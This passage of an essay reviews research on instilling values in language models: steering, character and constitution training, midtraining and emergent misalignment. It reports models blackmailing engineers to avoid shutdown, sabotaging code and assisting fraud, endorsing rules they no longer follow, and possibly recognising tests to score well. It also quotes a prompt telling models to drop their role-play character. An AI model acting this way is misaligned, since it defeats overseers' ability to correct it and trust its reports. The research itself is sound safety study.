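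Steering one behaviour also changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three models. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own target. Each of those also changed roughly 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

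The side effects were often lopsided. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict these side effects well. A vector that looked unrelated to refusal could still change how often the model refused. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a vector's effect would spread through later layers. Their method correctly predicted the direction of 68 to 78% of the side effects it flagged as large.

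Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that simply prompting the model beat every steering method they tested, and that fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought them close to fine-tuning by choosing and labelling the autoencoders' units more carefully.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough recent comparison, tested 23 methods on two models. Some newer steering methods made the models express the target concept more strongly than prompting did, but those methods also had more side effects than prompting on a combined measure of fluency, knowledge, reasoning and safety.

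The table shows some of their results for the smaller model. Another language model scored expression of the concept and relevance to the request, each from 0 to 2. The researchers had built the methods using English examples.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept (English) | Loss of relevance to the request (English) | Loss of relevance (four other languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
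| LoRA, a low-cost form of fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR, learned steering in every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

The last method is the most similar to the cheese vector and the weakest of the four. In the other languages, most methods still made the model express the concept, but its answers were usually less relevant and less fluent, which a test for the concept alone would have missed.

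Steering is useful for studying a network, and its strength is easy to adjust. As in the mazes, however, its effect ends when the editing stops, which limits its use as a way of giving a model a value.

### Training a character

Character training changes the weights, so it is a closer counterpart to installing a value. AI companies use it to shape how their assistants behave, but they have published few details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and applied it to three models with fewer than 10 billion weights each. They trained 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a deliberately harmful one, and one that puts the flourishing of humanity above all else, which is close to Byrnes's example of a concept to install. The procedure has three stages:

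1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person, such as a description of how the assistant uses humour.
2. A larger model answers prompts while following the constitution, and the smaller model answers the same prompts without it. Training makes the smaller model favour the larger one's answers.
3. The smaller model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. It then trains on this material.

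To find out what had changed, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, which a judge model then inferred from the answer. They scored about 150 traits with the Elo method that Brown and Young used for coloured shapes, and found that the models had also moved away from traits opposed to their constitution. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of the traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on a "loving" constitution.

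They also tried to make the models drop the character, for example by telling them to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. The trained models stayed in character more consistently, on average, than models that were only prompted or steered. In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained model wrote the next. A classifier then tried to identify the intended character from the second answer and scored 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Without the third stage, it scored 0.66 to 0.84.

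This is good evidence that training can make a model speak in a particular manner by default. It is weaker evidence about values, because the researchers describe character training as changing manner more than content. In their opening example, every character refuses to help someone buy steroids, each in its own style. A model could sound devoted to human flourishing and still do little to protect it when doing so conflicted with another goal. The claim that training did not reduce the models' abilities is slightly overstated. Training the flourishing character lowered one model's score on a test of truthfulness from 54.7% to 47.9%, although the same model improved on some other tests.

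### Teaching a constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* sets out the company's objectives for its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment. In earlier fictional scenarios, models from several companies took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down.

Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 rewarded good chat answers and involved no tool use. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of this training on a smaller model, the rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

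Training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the blackmail rate, almost to zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But according to Anthropic's post, as quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, this model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic had more success with documents about the constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, which could reduce agentic misalignment more than threefold.

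The company also tested whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), it took versions of a small model trained on different datasets, then trained them all further on tasks aimed at harmlessness. The better-aligned versions kept their lead on three measures throughout. This is encouraging, but rewarding harmlessness puts little pressure on a model's harmless values. Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains from a separate project, which automated alignment training, would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

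OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test in which the later training was more neutral. Midtraining means continuing to train a model on documents after pretraining and before it learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI used three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and the third on neither set. It then trained all three to solve mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

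On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies scored in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained without them. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in chats by making alignment more salient, whether the systems in them behaved well or badly. It presents these as early results for one kind of document, so they don't rule out other approaches, including Anthropic's.

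### Rules or profit

The closest counterpart to CoinRun is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), where models assign trading crews to jobs in an invented world. A model can follow the Charter, a set of rules that gives priority to qualified crews with the fewest recent jobs and does not include cost. It can instead follow Coin, the researchers' name for the motive of choosing the cheapest crew.

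The researchers midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on documents describing one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives pointed to the same crew, just as the coin and the wall lay in the same direction in CoinRun. In some runs, they replaced 164 (2%) of these examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive. In the final test, the two motives pointed to different choices.

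| Midtraining | Fine-tuning examples | Choices that fit the midtrained motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% favour Coin | 13% |
| Coin | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Coin | 2% favour Charter | 46% |

Midtraining therefore settled which motive the model acted on when fine-tuning left the question open, but a small number of conflicting examples could reverse the choice. This is less strange than it sounds, because the ambiguous examples contain no evidence about which motive is right. Suppose that midtraining leaves odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the Charter, and that each conflicting example halves them. After k such examples the odds are

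$$9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

With k = 4, the odds are 9 to 16, so the chance of following the Charter drops from 90% to 36%. Thousands of ambiguous examples would not raise that chance again, because each multiplies the odds by 1. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, but the rule shows why 164 examples can matter more than the other 8,028.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to teach the agent the intended goal. A few examples that distinguish the intended goal from other goals can therefore correct a model, or corrupt it if the people or programs that supply them get the answer wrong.

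In conversation, the model that had switched to profit still discussed and endorsed the Charter's rules about as often as the model that followed them, so an interview about its values would not have revealed the change. It had also become more sensitive to price, choosing the Charter's crew less often as that crew became more expensive.

Baines and colleagues also tested compliance with rules missing from the fine-tuning examples. This time, all the examples favoured the Charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. Charter midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The benefit shrank when the midtraining documents described those two clauses instead of demonstrating them. In an experiment with an invented programming language, models followed the rules missing from fine-tuning less and less as fine-tuning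 went on.

The results come mainly from one simple setting, usually with a single training run for each condition. Baines and colleagues expect AI companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. Even so, the shift from 90% to 13% is hard to dismiss, especially because similar effects appeared across models and amounts of midtraining.

### When earlier values persist

In the mazes, Brown and Young found that values from one stage of training persisted into the next and could block new ones. The results of the Charter experiment fit this finding fairly well, though they first appear to contradict it. In both experiments, the earlier value largely survived when later training didn't contradict it. The agent never saw in the second-stage mazes that its old goal had stopped earning reward, and the model never saw in the ambiguous examples that the Charter was wrong. When the model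 was trained on examples that conflicted with the Charter, the value gave way quickly.

Training that does not contradict a value does not always preserve it, though. Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation on the ambiguous tasks, with a model that did not reason before answering. The model ended up choosing profit slightly more often than the Charter. Charter midtraining made a difference of only 8% in this case, compared with 34% after imitation.

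They also trained a version that reasoned before answering, which kept more of the Charter's influence. It often used the rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, to narrow down the crews, and then picked the cheapest one anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### When narrow training changes broad conduct

Later training can also change a model's behaviour far beyond the tasks in its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of the misaligned answers supported AI systems enslaving people.

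Training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both versions, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The model seems to have learned something like "act as an assistant that deceives its user", which applies to many subjects besides programming.

Emergent misalignment loosely resembles the feature confusion in the coloured-shape mazes, although it spreads much further and the mechanisms may be quite different. It also shows that 6,000 narrow examples can partly undo the extensive training that made GPT-4o a safe assistant. Most answers to the selected questions were still acceptable, so the earlier training still had some effect.

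In OpenAI's experiment, the copy trained on stories of badly behaved AI systems showed no similar decline, doing no worse than the untreated copy on questions from this line of research. This may be because the stories describe some other AI, whereas the coding examples train the assistant's own conduct. But OpenAI's copies, unlike Betley's model, also went through reasoning training between the documents and the tests, so the comparison cannot show whether this explanation is right.

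### Concepts that exist before any reward

The main argument for expecting better results in language models is that they learn thousands of human concepts from text before reinforcement learning begins. A maze agent starts with random weights, and reward shapes the features it uses to recognise its goal. If the coin is always at the wall, training does little to make the network develop a separate concept of a coin. A language model's training text includes accounts of puppet governments, forged records and managers who have lost track of their own companies, so the model has had plenty of material for distinguishing real human control from the appearance of it.

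On this view, training only has to select a concept the model already has, which should take much less evidence than building one. Character training gives this some support, since training on a constitution of about ten statements also shifted traits it didn't mention. Emergent misalignment gives it some support too, since the stated purpose of the code affected the results more than the code itself did.

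The counter-argument is that a model can have a concept without the reward teaching it to value that concept. A model that understands human control also understands what looks like control to a grader, what earns approval, and what completes the task with the least effort. If these all fit the training examples, a model with more concepts has more possible proxies to learn. The Charter experiment is direct evidence for this. The model had both concepts and could explain the one its developers wanted, but its choices depended on which motive the last few informative examples had favoured.

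The argument from pretraining weakens one reason for pessimism, which is that the agent may lack the target concept. But a missing concept was probably not the main problem in CoinRun, because agents of the same kind learned to find coins once the coins' positions varied. A language model faces the same ambiguity if its training examples, like the original levels, don't separate the target concept from something that accompanies it.

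Pretrained concepts could still make the gap easier to close. Developers can describe the intended distinction in words, and Baines and colleagues found that such descriptions influence the choice, though they were not a reliable substitute for demonstrations. Developers can also ask a capable model to list rival interpretations and write examples that separate them. They would still have to make sure that later rewards did not favour one of the rivals.

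### Size, self-knowledge, long tasks and tests

Some of these effects depend on model size. GLM-4.5-Air has roughly 30,000 times as many weights as the network that controlled the mouse. Midtraining had no effect on the behaviour of a 4-billion-weight model at any dose Baines and colleagues tried, but it affected models with 12 billion weights or more. Experiments on tiny agents therefore could not have shown that a written description can change what a model pursues. The larger models were still susceptible to conflicting examples.

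Language models can also describe themselves, which the mouse could not. Maiya and colleagues used this ability to strengthen a character, and it might help with concepts such as "I am being sincerely helpful", which Byrnes set aside because they refer to the agent's own motives. But the profit-seeking model endorsed rules it no longer followed, so a model's account of its values needs checking against choices that require it to give something up.

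Language models acting as agents also do longer and more varied tasks than maze agents. A maze episode lasts at most a few hundred steps, while a language model may write code, send messages and handle money over a long period. In Anthropic's tests, models that behaved well in conversation did not reliably behave well in such work. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report further failures by leading models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. So even the systems that receive the most training to set their values still fail in these ways.

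Finally, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI notes that documents about alignment could improve a model's scores by making it better at spotting tests, without making it better aligned. The gridworld agent that learned to avoid only labelled ghosts had a simple version of this ability. A low blackmail rate after training on artificial blackmail scenarios could mean that the model's values have changed, or that it has learned to recognise such scenarios. A separating test distinguishes two goals only if the agent would make the same choice when it believed nobody was checking.
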